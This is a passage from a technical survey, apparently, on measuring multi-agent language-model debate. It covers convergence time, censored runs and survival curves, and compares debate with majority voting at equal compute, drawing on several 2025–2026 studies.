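Agents can just as easily give the same answer for different reasons. Agent 3 might reach 15 by forgetting the discount and agent 4 by counting an item twice. Two agents could also reach the correct answer by different methods, one using algebra and the other working through the cases. That kind of agreement is stronger evidence for the answer than two copies of one argument, provided the agents really used the methods they describe.

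Embedding diversity therefore does not establish whether agents agree. Patel recommends checking, on a separate sample, whether the distance between rationales predicts disagreement between answers. If it does not, the distance should not be used to decide how many independent votes a committee has. Another option is to measure what *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) calls logical diversity, using models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. These models are better suited to detecting a missing "not", but they would still need testing on the rationales in question.

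## Measuring how long agreement takes

Every extra round of discussion requires one more model call per agent, so developers often stop a debate as soon as the agents agree. In an example from *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), three agents agreed on a school maths answer after one round. Stopping there took four calls, including one to a judge model that checked for agreement. A fixed five-round debate would have added twelve agent calls. The number of rounds until a group meets a stated criterion of agreement is called its convergence time. Researchers can also use it to test whether a change to the prompts slows a group's loss of diversity. The measured time depends heavily on the criterion and on how researchers treat groups that never meet it.

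### Criteria of agreement

Common criteria give different times for the five-agent log.

| Criterion | When the log meets it |
|---|---|
| At least 80% of agents give the same answer | Round 1 |
| Entropy at most half its starting value | Round 1 (0.72 of 1.52 bits) |
| At least 90% of agents give the same answer | Round 2 |
| First unanimous round | Round 2 |
| Unanimity in two rounds running | Not within the log |
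| No further changes | Round 2, if nobody changes later |

With five agents, 90 per cent agreement means all five. Among 25 agents, it would allow two dissenters.

A group can also stop changing its answers without agreeing. In the solo run, the only change comes in round 1, and three different answers remain. By the "no further changes" criterion, the agents therefore settle one round earlier alone than in discussion.

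A group's first unanimous round can happen by chance. Suppose five agents ignore one another and each picks one of two answers at random in every round. All five match in 6 per cent of rounds, so 48 per cent of such groups are unanimous at least once in ten rounds. Requiring three unanimous rounds in a row removes nearly all of these chance agreements, but it can also miss real agreement. If five agents each give the group's answer 95 per cent of the time, all three rounds are unanimous in only 46 per cent of three-round stretches. If at least four of the five must give that answer in each round, 93 per cent of stretches qualify.

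A debate that stops at the first agreement cannot show whether the agreement would have lasted. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) tested this with agents that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. In 651 cases where the agents agreed in round 1, it continued the debate to round 5. The agreement proved stable, but the share of cases with a wrong consensus was 5.0 per cent in round 1 and 5.1 per cent in round 5, so the extra rounds did not correct the early mistakes. Agreement was less stable in *The Consistency Illusion*, where one round of standard debate left more questions without a majority answer.

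*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) let groups of three agents debate for twelve rounds and recorded the last round in which any agent changed its answer. Changes became rare as agreement spread. This measure is least reliable near the end of a run, because it misses any changes that a still-unsettled group would have made after round 12.

### Rounds, messages and meetings

A convergence time also needs a unit. In a simultaneous debate, one round among five agents produces five messages. Experiments on how conventions form often use a naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose a word and score points if the words match. The agents are not told to agree as a population.

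*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measures time in population rounds. Each population round has as many pairwise meetings as there are agents, so an agent takes part in two meetings per round on average. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) counts each meeting as a round, so its runs of 1,600 rounds with 16 agents equal 100 population rounds.

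Whether large groups appear slower to agree can depend on the unit used to measure time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents choose among ten letters. With three of the four models, the groups had settled on a shared convention by population round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents took a comparable number of population rounds. But 15 population rounds are 360 meetings among 24 agents and 3,000 among 200, so the larger group agrees about as fast for each agent but costs about eight times as much to run.

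Flint and colleagues counted a group as having reached consensus once at least 98 per cent of its meetings over the last three population rounds were matches. With 24 agents, this allows one mismatch in 72 meetings. Because the criterion covers three rounds, the shortest possible time is 3, even if every agent chooses the same word from the start. A reported time of 4 means that almost perfect matching had begun by about round 1.

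Groups that begin in agreement should be analyzed separately. In Shu's experiment, the agents agreed unanimously on many of the code samples before any discussion, and including these convergence times of zero would greatly lower the average. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes its consensus rate only over questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

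### Runs that end before agreement

Most experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds. If a group has not agreed by then, its convergence time is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than the run.

Suppose researchers run ten discussions for up to ten rounds each. Seven groups agree, at rounds 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three never do. The mean over the seven groups that agreed is 3.6 rounds. This mean can fall when agreement becomes harder to reach. If a new prompt stopped the two slowest of these groups from agreeing at all, the mean would drop to 2.8. The median over all ten runs is 4.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, and it does not depend on when, or whether, the three unfinished groups would have agreed.

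The standard remedy is a survival curve, which shows the share of groups still without agreement after each round. The Kaplan–Meier formula computes it as

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of groups still running without agreement at the start of round $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that agree in that round.

| Round | Groups without agreement at the start | Groups that agree | Chance of agreeing | Curve after the round |
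|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| 7 to 10 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

Fewer groups agree in rounds 4 to 6 than in earlier rounds, mainly because fewer have yet to agree. Each remaining group's chance of agreeing hardly changes through round 6. The curve is flat after that, which suggests that the last three groups may be stuck, though three groups are too few to be sure.

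When every run has the same limit, the curve is a simple count, but the formula is useful when runs stop at different times. If one of the three unfinished runs had crashed after round 3, it would count towards $n_j$ up to that round and then drop out, and the curve would end at 24 per cent. Treating the crashed run as permanent disagreement would give 30 per cent, and deleting it would give 22 per cent. The formula assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how close they are to agreement. That assumption fails if, for example, the most divided groups write the longest messages and run out of space in the prompt.

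The restricted mean summarises the curve in one number, which is 5.5 rounds here. It is the average run length when each unfinished run is counted as lasting to the limit, and it equals the area under the curve up to the limit. Restricted means can be compared across conditions only if every condition uses the same limit.

Researchers already use these methods to time other events in language-model experiments. *CulSTAR* (2026) times the first loss of cultural consistency in a conversation, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) times an agent's decision to end an episode, with a limit of 20 steps. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) times how long agents hold out while they see peers wait or give in, and adds error bars with Greenwood's formula. In the ten-run example, that formula would put error bars from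 about 2 to 58 per cent around the final 30 per cent.

Studies of agreement still commonly average the time taken over only the discussions that reached it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) paired agents with different personas who disagreed about a moral dilemma. Each debate lasted up to five turns but ended early if the agents' ratings of who was to blame became similar. In most models, agents with libertarian-right personas needed fewer turns to agree, while those with authoritarian personas had longer debates and agreed less often. The average number of turns covers only debates that reached consensus, so it leaves out more of the hard cases for authoritarian personas, and the true difference in speed is probably larger.

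The proportion of censored debates can also vary widely between tasks. Under the stopping rule in *Sequential Consensus*, a debate ends in consensus, ends without consensus, or reaches the round limit undecided. Only 0.5 per cent of debates on the maths benchmark GSM8K reached the limit, compared with 99.5 per cent on MMLU, where the judge's scores hardly separated agreement from disagreement. An average time to a decision on MMLU would therefore cover only the 0.5 per cent of debates that ended before the limit.

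### The halving round

Groups that discuss opinions may never agree completely, so Fadel and colleagues measured the halving round, the first round in which a group's stance variance is at most half its starting value. The mean halving round was 2.84 in their groups of 25 agents. They count the first statements as round 1, so the variance halved after fewer than two exchanges on average. Agents took longer to stop changing, with a median of about six rounds in earlier runs.

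Discussion explains only part of this speed. The solo agents also lost nearly half their variance in the first step, so a group needed only a small further loss to cross the threshold. One could instead time the effect of discussion by recording the first round in which the group's variance falls to half that of the solo agents in the same round.

Fadel and colleagues also used the halving round to test three prompt strategies. In one, called Private Anchor, agents wrote a private reply as well as a public one, with an instruction to lean on their own view in the public reply. In another, agents had to reason from an observation about their own role. In the third, already described, each agent was asked twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. The last column below counts groups that never halved as 10, the length of the run.

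| Condition | Groups that halved (of 108) | Mean among those groups | Restricted mean, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 105 | 2.84 | 3.0 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 89 | 3.88 | 5.0 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 104 | 2.85 | 3.1 |
| Both orders | 91 | 3.95 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning from a role | 84 | 3.64 | 5.1 |

Fadel and colleagues summarise the gain as a delay of about one round, which matches the means among groups that halved. Those means exclude groups that never halved, of which there were 17 to 24 in each of the three successful series but only 3 in the baseline. Including every group roughly doubles the delay to two rounds and makes role-based reasoning's delay the largest of the three instead of the smallest. Their significance tests include the groups that never halved, ranking them later than every observed round.

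With Private Anchor, public replies kept their variety for longer, but the variance of private replies halved as early as it did without any strategy. The agents therefore showed one another more disagreement without becoming more varied in private. Even with the strategies, variance had halved in most groups by round 10, so Fadel and colleagues recommend combining any delaying strategy with a limit on the number of rounds.

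### Group size and networks

Flint and colleagues simulated naming games between two words, using choice probabilities extracted from four models. Small groups agreed within a few population rounds, often on whichever word gained an early lead by chance. In medium-sized groups, most runs were fairly quick but a few took much longer, so the mean would overstate the typical time. Above a certain size, which varied by model and word pair, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word and took similar amounts of time.

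Who meets whom can matter more than the number of agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same probabilities in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. With 10,000 agents based on the model QwQ-32B, restricting each agent to four fixed partners made agreement 1.3 to 12.2 times slower than letting any two agents meet, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners, the slowdown was at most 1.8 times, and with 256 it almost disappeared. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, as the network had no detectable effect for three of its eleven word pairs and the order was reversed for another three.

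For one Llama pair, "young" and "old", the network determined whether populations agreed at all. When any agent could meet any other, no population agreed within 100,000 population rounds. When each agent had four fixed partners, every population agreed, with median times of 64 to 79 rounds. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the number of partners but reshuffled them before every meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

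The pair "more" and "less" shows why agreement times should be reported with the share of runs that reached agreement. On the four-partner network with 1,000 agents, 10 per cent of runs agreed, and the median time was 508 rounds. That median can describe only the runs that agreed, because nine in ten runs had not agreed when the simulation ended, so there is no median for all runs.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how many meetings it took for the number of words in use to stay close to its final level. When agents remembered ten meetings, those in tightly clustered networks settled after 190 meetings, compared with 615 in networks with shorter paths between agents. When agents remembered only two, the clustered networks took longer, 926 meetings compared with 419. The clustered networks kept more competing words in both cases, so with the longer memory they settled quickly by dividing into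 groups with their own conventions.

### How temperature delays or undoes agreement

Random sampling can stop agents from agreeing or make one of them abandon an answer that the group already shares. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) sorted discussions about how to label text into those that agreed at once, agreed later or never agreed. Higher temperature made immediate agreement less likely in every model, with odds ratios from 0.07 to 0.59. An odds ratio of 0.07 would reduce a 50 per cent chance of immediate agreement to about 7 per cent. Late agreement and lasting disagreement both became more likely. Measuring them separately shows that higher temperature prevented agreement in some discussions as well as delaying it in others.

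In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied temperature from 0.05 to 2.0 in groups of 50 to 150 agents. Each agent kept a list of words. When a speaker offered a word, the listener's model answered yes or no. If it answered yes, both agents deleted every other word from their lists. Otherwise, the listener added the word to its list unless it was already there. The group had agreed when only one word remained across all the lists.

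Llama 3.1 8B agents took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest. As temperature rose, they more often rejected words they already had and accepted unfamiliar ones, which made them abandon words they had begun to share. The time for Mistral 7B agents did not change with temperature, because their answers remained consistent.

The result for Phi-3 14B was unclear, partly because of censoring. The fitted trend suggested that agreement was slower at higher temperatures, but its margin of error was wide, and the slowest groups in the main experiment were those at the lowest temperature. Agents in those groups collected more than 30 words each on average, and their lists were still about that long when the simulation ended after 175,000 meetings. De Nobili and colleagues report that these groups failed to agree within the run, but state elsewhere that agreement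 was always reached. They plotted medians and marked points where at least one run was unfinished, which is better than averaging only the finished runs, but a trend fitted through these points treats lower bounds as exact times.

They also tested only one prompt, which asked whether to "add" a word even though answering yes deleted all the other words. Different wording might change how each model responds to temperature.

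### Fast agreement on a wrong answer

In the five-agent log, all the agents agree on the wrong answer in two rounds. If agent 1 had held out for 12, the group would have taken longer to agree but could still have reached the right answer. How quickly agents agree often depends on how much they agreed at the start. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, consensus usually formed around an answer that two of the three agents had given initially, including when that answer was wrong.

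Slow agreement can also be wrong. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, cases that remained ambiguous after two rounds tended to end in a mistaken consensus that the document was irrelevant. *Relational Priors* therefore reports the share of new agreements that are correct alongside the consensus rate. For the five-agent log, the consensus rate is 100 per cent and the share of correct agreements is zero.

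The same separation can be plotted over time, with separate lines for groups that have agreed on the correct answer, groups that have agreed on a wrong answer and groups still divided. In the ten-run example, suppose the groups that agreed at rounds 2, 3, 3 and 5 were right and those that agreed at rounds 2, 4 and 6 were wrong. By round 10, 40 per cent have agreed correctly, 30 per cent have agreed wrongly and 30 per cent remain divided. Treating the wrong agreements as censored would overstate correct agreement at 46 per cent, because the Kaplan–Meier formula would treat those groups as if they could still agree on the right answer.

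## Judging whether the discussion improved the group's answer

The five agents in the log agree on 15, which is wrong, but the discussion may not have caused the group's mistake, because 15 also wins the vote when the agents reconsider alone. Compared with the solo run, the discussion changed agent 1's answer from correct to wrong but did not change the group's answer.

Developers who use only the group's answer need to compare the vote after discussion with a vote among the same agents' first answers and a vote after each agent has reconsidered alone. They also need to measure how much compute each of the three uses.

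### Three votes and their cost

Hao and colleagues made this comparison with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents answered a question a second time only if they had disagreed on it.

| Procedure | Accuracy of the group's answer (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answers | 75.13 | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35 | 4,469 |
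| Vote after seeing peers' bare answers | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasoning | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Full discussion and solo reconsideration both improved on the first vote by 1.1 percentage points, so comparing only the first and last votes would give discussion too much credit. Full discussion also used 57 per cent more tokens than solo reconsideration. The two procedures gave different majority answers on some questions, with full discussion correcting 107 that solo reconsideration got wrong and missing 107 that it got right.

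The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points across all 4,900 questions. Only 1,040 of those questions went to a second round, and on them alone the interval corresponds to almost 3 points either way, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

Individual answers to the disputed questions did improve: 36.9 per cent were correct at first, 42.2 per cent after solo reconsideration and 45.9 per cent after full discussion. A vote can miss such an improvement because its result changes only when a different answer takes the lead. Suppose three of five agents are right on one question and one of five on another, and the rest share a wrong answer. If discussion raises these numbers to five and two, individual accuracy rises from 40 to 70 per cent, but the group still gets the first question right and the second wrong. The vote can even get worse while individual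 accuracy rises. Suppose instead that three agents are right on the first question and none on the second before discussion, and two are right on each afterwards. If the other agents share a wrong answer each time, the total number of correct answers rises from three to four, but the group now gets both questions wrong.

### Spending the same budget on more answers

A developer with a fixed budget also needs to compare the discussion with a larger vote. The 7,019 tokens would have been enough for about ten first answers. Voting among ten answers might not have helped much here, since the copies of GPT-4o ran at temperature 0 and agreed on nearly four questions in five.

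*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with independent voting for a pool of 23 models. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine replies, so the control was a vote among nine independent replies from the same model. Debate beat a single agent but not this control. Matching the number of replies still gives debate more compute, because agents in later rounds also have to process a growing transcript. Teams of different models did overturn 63.7 per cent of wrong initial majorities, and teams of identical models 42.9 per cent, but independent voting produced at least as many correct answers from the same number of replies.

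In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens used by voting and debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems, a vote among seven answers was right 86.4 per cent of the time and used 5,200 tokens per problem. A three-agent debate was right 74.8 per cent of the time, less often than a single answer (80.0 per cent), and used 11,800 tokens per problem. Debate was sometimes more accurate than voting. With GPT-4.1-mini on harder problems, it scored 86.4 per cent against the vote's 84.7, but used two and a half times as many tokens.

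*Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate at an equal budget. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, an agent holds a count of belief for each possible answer. Its chance of giving answer $k$ is that answer's share of the total count. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts, then draws an answer from those probabilities.) After each round, it adds one for every reply it reads, including its own:

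$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + c_{i,t}^{(k)}, \qquad p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s count for answer $k$ in round $t$, $c_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is the number of previous-round replies that gave answer $k$, and $p_{i,t}$ is the agent's belief in the correct answer, which is numbered 1.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so $p = 3/5 = 0.6$. Each of the five replies is correct with probability 0.6, which makes three correct replies the expected number. The expected new belief is

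$$\frac{3 + 5 \times 0.6}{5 + 5} = 0.6.$$

In a particular debate, five correct replies raise the belief to 0.8 and five wrong ones lower it to 0.3, but the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6. This makes the belief a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

The theorem concerns each agent's belief, and the vote behaves differently. If five agents reply independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But all five have now read the same replies, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a vote taken then is right only 66.7 per cent of the time. In this example, the first vote provides the entire gain and the exchange slightly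 reduces it.

The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose replies it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a line may not. Suppose three agents start with one count for each of two answers, each reads only its own and its neighbours' replies, and only an agent at one end answers correctly. Their beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief of 0.4 is now above the average of 0.38, so its expected belief will fall. Breaking the condition therefore doesn't guarantee improvement.

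A stronger assumption is that agents only count answers, so a careful proof counts the same as a careless guess, and an agent never notices an error by reading another agent's response. Whether language models behave this way has to be tested experimentally.

To test whether discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged, Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over five rounds, and they describe the lines as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, this description fits four of the seven benchmarks, including professional medicine, where accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent, which is hard to call flat, and a steady loss would contradict the hypothesis as much as a steady gain. The plotted rounds also seem to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, single Qwen agents averaged 81.4 per cent, but the first plotted value is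 54.0, so the largest change may have happened before the first plotted round.

### Voting and debate on seven benchmarks

The main experiment used five copies of one model. The table gives percentage accuracy for the version in which all agents read one another's responses for two rounds.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | First vote | Debate | Llama 3.1 8B: one agent | First vote | Debate |
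|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
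| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Voting has the higher average for both models, but for Qwen its lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, debate averages about 1.3 points higher than voting. Many of the gaps are tiny, and the one on formal logic is two questions out of 126. For Llama, voting scores higher on five of the seven benchmarks.

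The method used to extract answers from replies can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen's GSM8K replies with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate paper, debate scored 75.3 per cent and voting 67.0. When they used a fixed answer format and their own extractor, voting scored 94.0 per cent and debate 88.7. Some of debate's early reputation may therefore come from replies that the extraction program failed to read.

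They also tested rules meant to favour correct answers. Freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires the answer key, raised Qwen's average to 82.9 per cent after five rounds. Part of that gain comes from giving each agent several attempts and keeping any that succeed. Two rules that need no answer key, one of which lets agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, reached about 76.3 per cent after two rounds. This was better than ordinary debate but just below the first vote.

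### Breaking the martingale

If agents give more weight to replies that are more likely to be right, expected belief in the correct answer rises. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, if a correct reply adds 1.2 and a wrong one adds 0.8, the expected belief after one exchange is about 0.64 instead of 0.6. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves the general result for confidence scores that correlate with correctness. Models are often confident when wrong, so the agents in that study were trained to state their confidence more accurately and to use other agents' scores.

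The same paper tries to improve the starting point by drawing ten first answers and keeping the most varied set of five. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The method leaves the updating rule neutral. The proof that it helps also assumes that a group with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is doubtful when the extra answers displace correct ones. On the full MMLU benchmark, diverse starts alone scored about two points lower than a plain vote for both models.

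Combining diverse starts with trained confidence beat the vote in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Training itself may explain some of the gain, because the vote appears to come from untrained copies. The combined method also draws ten first answers, while the vote uses five. A better test of the confidence reward is the comparison with agents that were trained to pick the best answer but not rewarded for accurate confidence. Agents trained with the reward did better in 15 of those 16 comparisons, though often narrowly.

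*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the model with a "private critique", extra counts that an agent assigns after examining the replies. Suppose the critique adds 2 counts. If the agent divided them according to its current belief of 0.6, the correct answer would get 1.2. If the agent's judgement instead gives the correct answer 1.5 on average, the expected belief rises to $(3+3+1.5)/12 = 0.625$. The same advantage moves the belief less in each later round because the total count keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated, which makes voting less effective. This would explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two of debate.

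To train this skill, Liu and colleagues showed a model two of its own solutions to a maths problem and rewarded it for a correct final answer. With ordinary training, groups of five Qwen3-8B agents went from 54.2 per cent in the first vote to 53.6 after one exchange, averaged over four maths benchmarks. With debate training and pairs chosen to contain the two most common answers, they went from 56.7 to 61.6. This is direct evidence that a discussion can improve on its own first vote, but the average gives small competition sets the same weight as a 500-problem benchmark on which the gain was 0.2 points. It is also unclear whether discussion beats a vote among the same number of solo replies. A larger vote among the same model's solo answers averaged 65.0 per cent, using 32 answers per problem on three benchmarks and four on the other. Five agents answering twice write only ten replies, so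 the fair comparison would be a vote among ten solo answers.

Another way to avoid the neutral case is to discuss only some questions. Yoa and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work in which discussion can amplify a correct first answer if at least one agent has it. In their method, one agent answers alone and consults peers, one at a time, only if its token probabilities indicate doubt. On the 500 maths problems, this scored 87.2 per cent with 1,100 tokens per problem. Running it five times and voting scored 88.0 per cent with 5,400 tokens, compared with 86.4 per cent for the ordinary seven-answer vote with 5,200. The comparison is fair because the two use nearly the same number of tokens, but the gain is small, at eight problems in 500.

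*When Debate Helps* (2026) combines the two requirements that recur in these results: some agent must propose the right answer, and the group must be able to recognise it, for example by checking the work, even when most agents disagree with it.

### Making agents more independent

Reducing conformity does not supply that recognition. Hao and colleagues chose which agents to prompt in their independence experiment using a simple statistical model trained on information available before the exchange. When the model compared a random agent that adopted a peer's answer with a random agent that did not, it ranked the adopter as more likely to adopt 80 per cent of the time. Harmful adoptions were much harder to predict, with a score of 66 per cent on the same measure, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

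Among the 20% of agents with the highest predicted risk of adopting a peer's answer, the prompt reduced harmful flips to that answer by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial flips by 2.1 points. Moves from one wrong answer to another fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0.

When the answer key was used to select agents that were correct and stable alone, the same kind of prompt cut harmful adoption by 13.6 points in the highest-risk fifth and raised accuracy by 14.6. Telling an agent to stand firm is good advice if the agent is right, but a developer usually doesn't know whether it is.

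### Questions without a correct answer

Debates about a city plan or a political opinion have no answer key, so *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) scores how the discussion went. In each of $T$ rounds, each of $A$ agents takes a stance $x_a^t$ from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a judge model gives the reasoning behind it a score $q_a^t$ from 0 to 1.

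Engagement is the average change of stance, weighted by the quality of the reasoning:

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}|.$$

Responsiveness measures how often agents move closer to the previous average stance of the others, again weighted by quality. For influence, an agent earns credit $q_b^t$ whenever another agent $b$ moves closer to its earlier stance. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all the credit, then

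$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A},$$

which is 0 when influence is evenly shared and 1 when one agent has all of it.

Suppose three agents start at −2, 1 and 2, and the first moves to 0 with reasoning rated 0.8 while the others don't move. Engagement is $0.8 \times 2/3 \approx 0.53$. The move counts as responsive, and the second and third agents each receive 0.8 of influence, which gives an asymmetry of 0.37. Both get full credit for the same move, as in a persuasion matrix.

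A fourth measure, balance, is high when disagreement shrinks gradually and low when it collapses in one round or swings back and forth. It divides the largest one-round fall in the spread of stances by the total fall, so it is not very meaningful for a group that ends as divided as it began.

Pitre and colleagues first tested the measures by deliberately spoiling debates. Telling agents never to change position cut engagement by 81 per cent, and making them ignore one another cut responsiveness by 79 per cent. A dominant agent reduced the evenness of influence by 83 per cent. These results show that the formulas respond to the faults they are meant to detect, but a score for changing position is almost certain to fall when agents are told not to change.

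The comparison with human judgement is more informative. For each of two subjects, city planning and politics, three people compared 60 pairs of debates and chose the debate in each pair with better deliberation. The table shows, for debates among GPT-4o agents, how often each measure picked the debate that most of them preferred. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Measure | City planning (%) | Politics (%) |
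|---|---|---|
| Whether the group agreed | 57 | 55 |
| Score from a judge model | 63 | 60 |
| Engagement | 68 | 67 |
| Responsiveness | 73 | 71 |
| Balance | 70 | 69 |
| Evenness of influence | 76 | 70 |
| All four process measures | 75 | 74 |

Agreement did barely better than chance, which is a reason not to treat consensus as success. The lead of the process measures is less certain. With 60 pairs, a rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points. The instructions also favoured those measures by asking people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence.

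On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where the right answer was known, the average process score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the first majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, while groups with low scores did so 40 per cent of the time. Some of that gap is automatic, because a group cannot recover unless agents change their answers, and changing answers raises engagement.

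The measures also have no solo baseline, so an agent that is only drifting back to its usual stance can count as responsive. Scoring solo replies as if the agents had read one another would show how much of each score arises without discussion.
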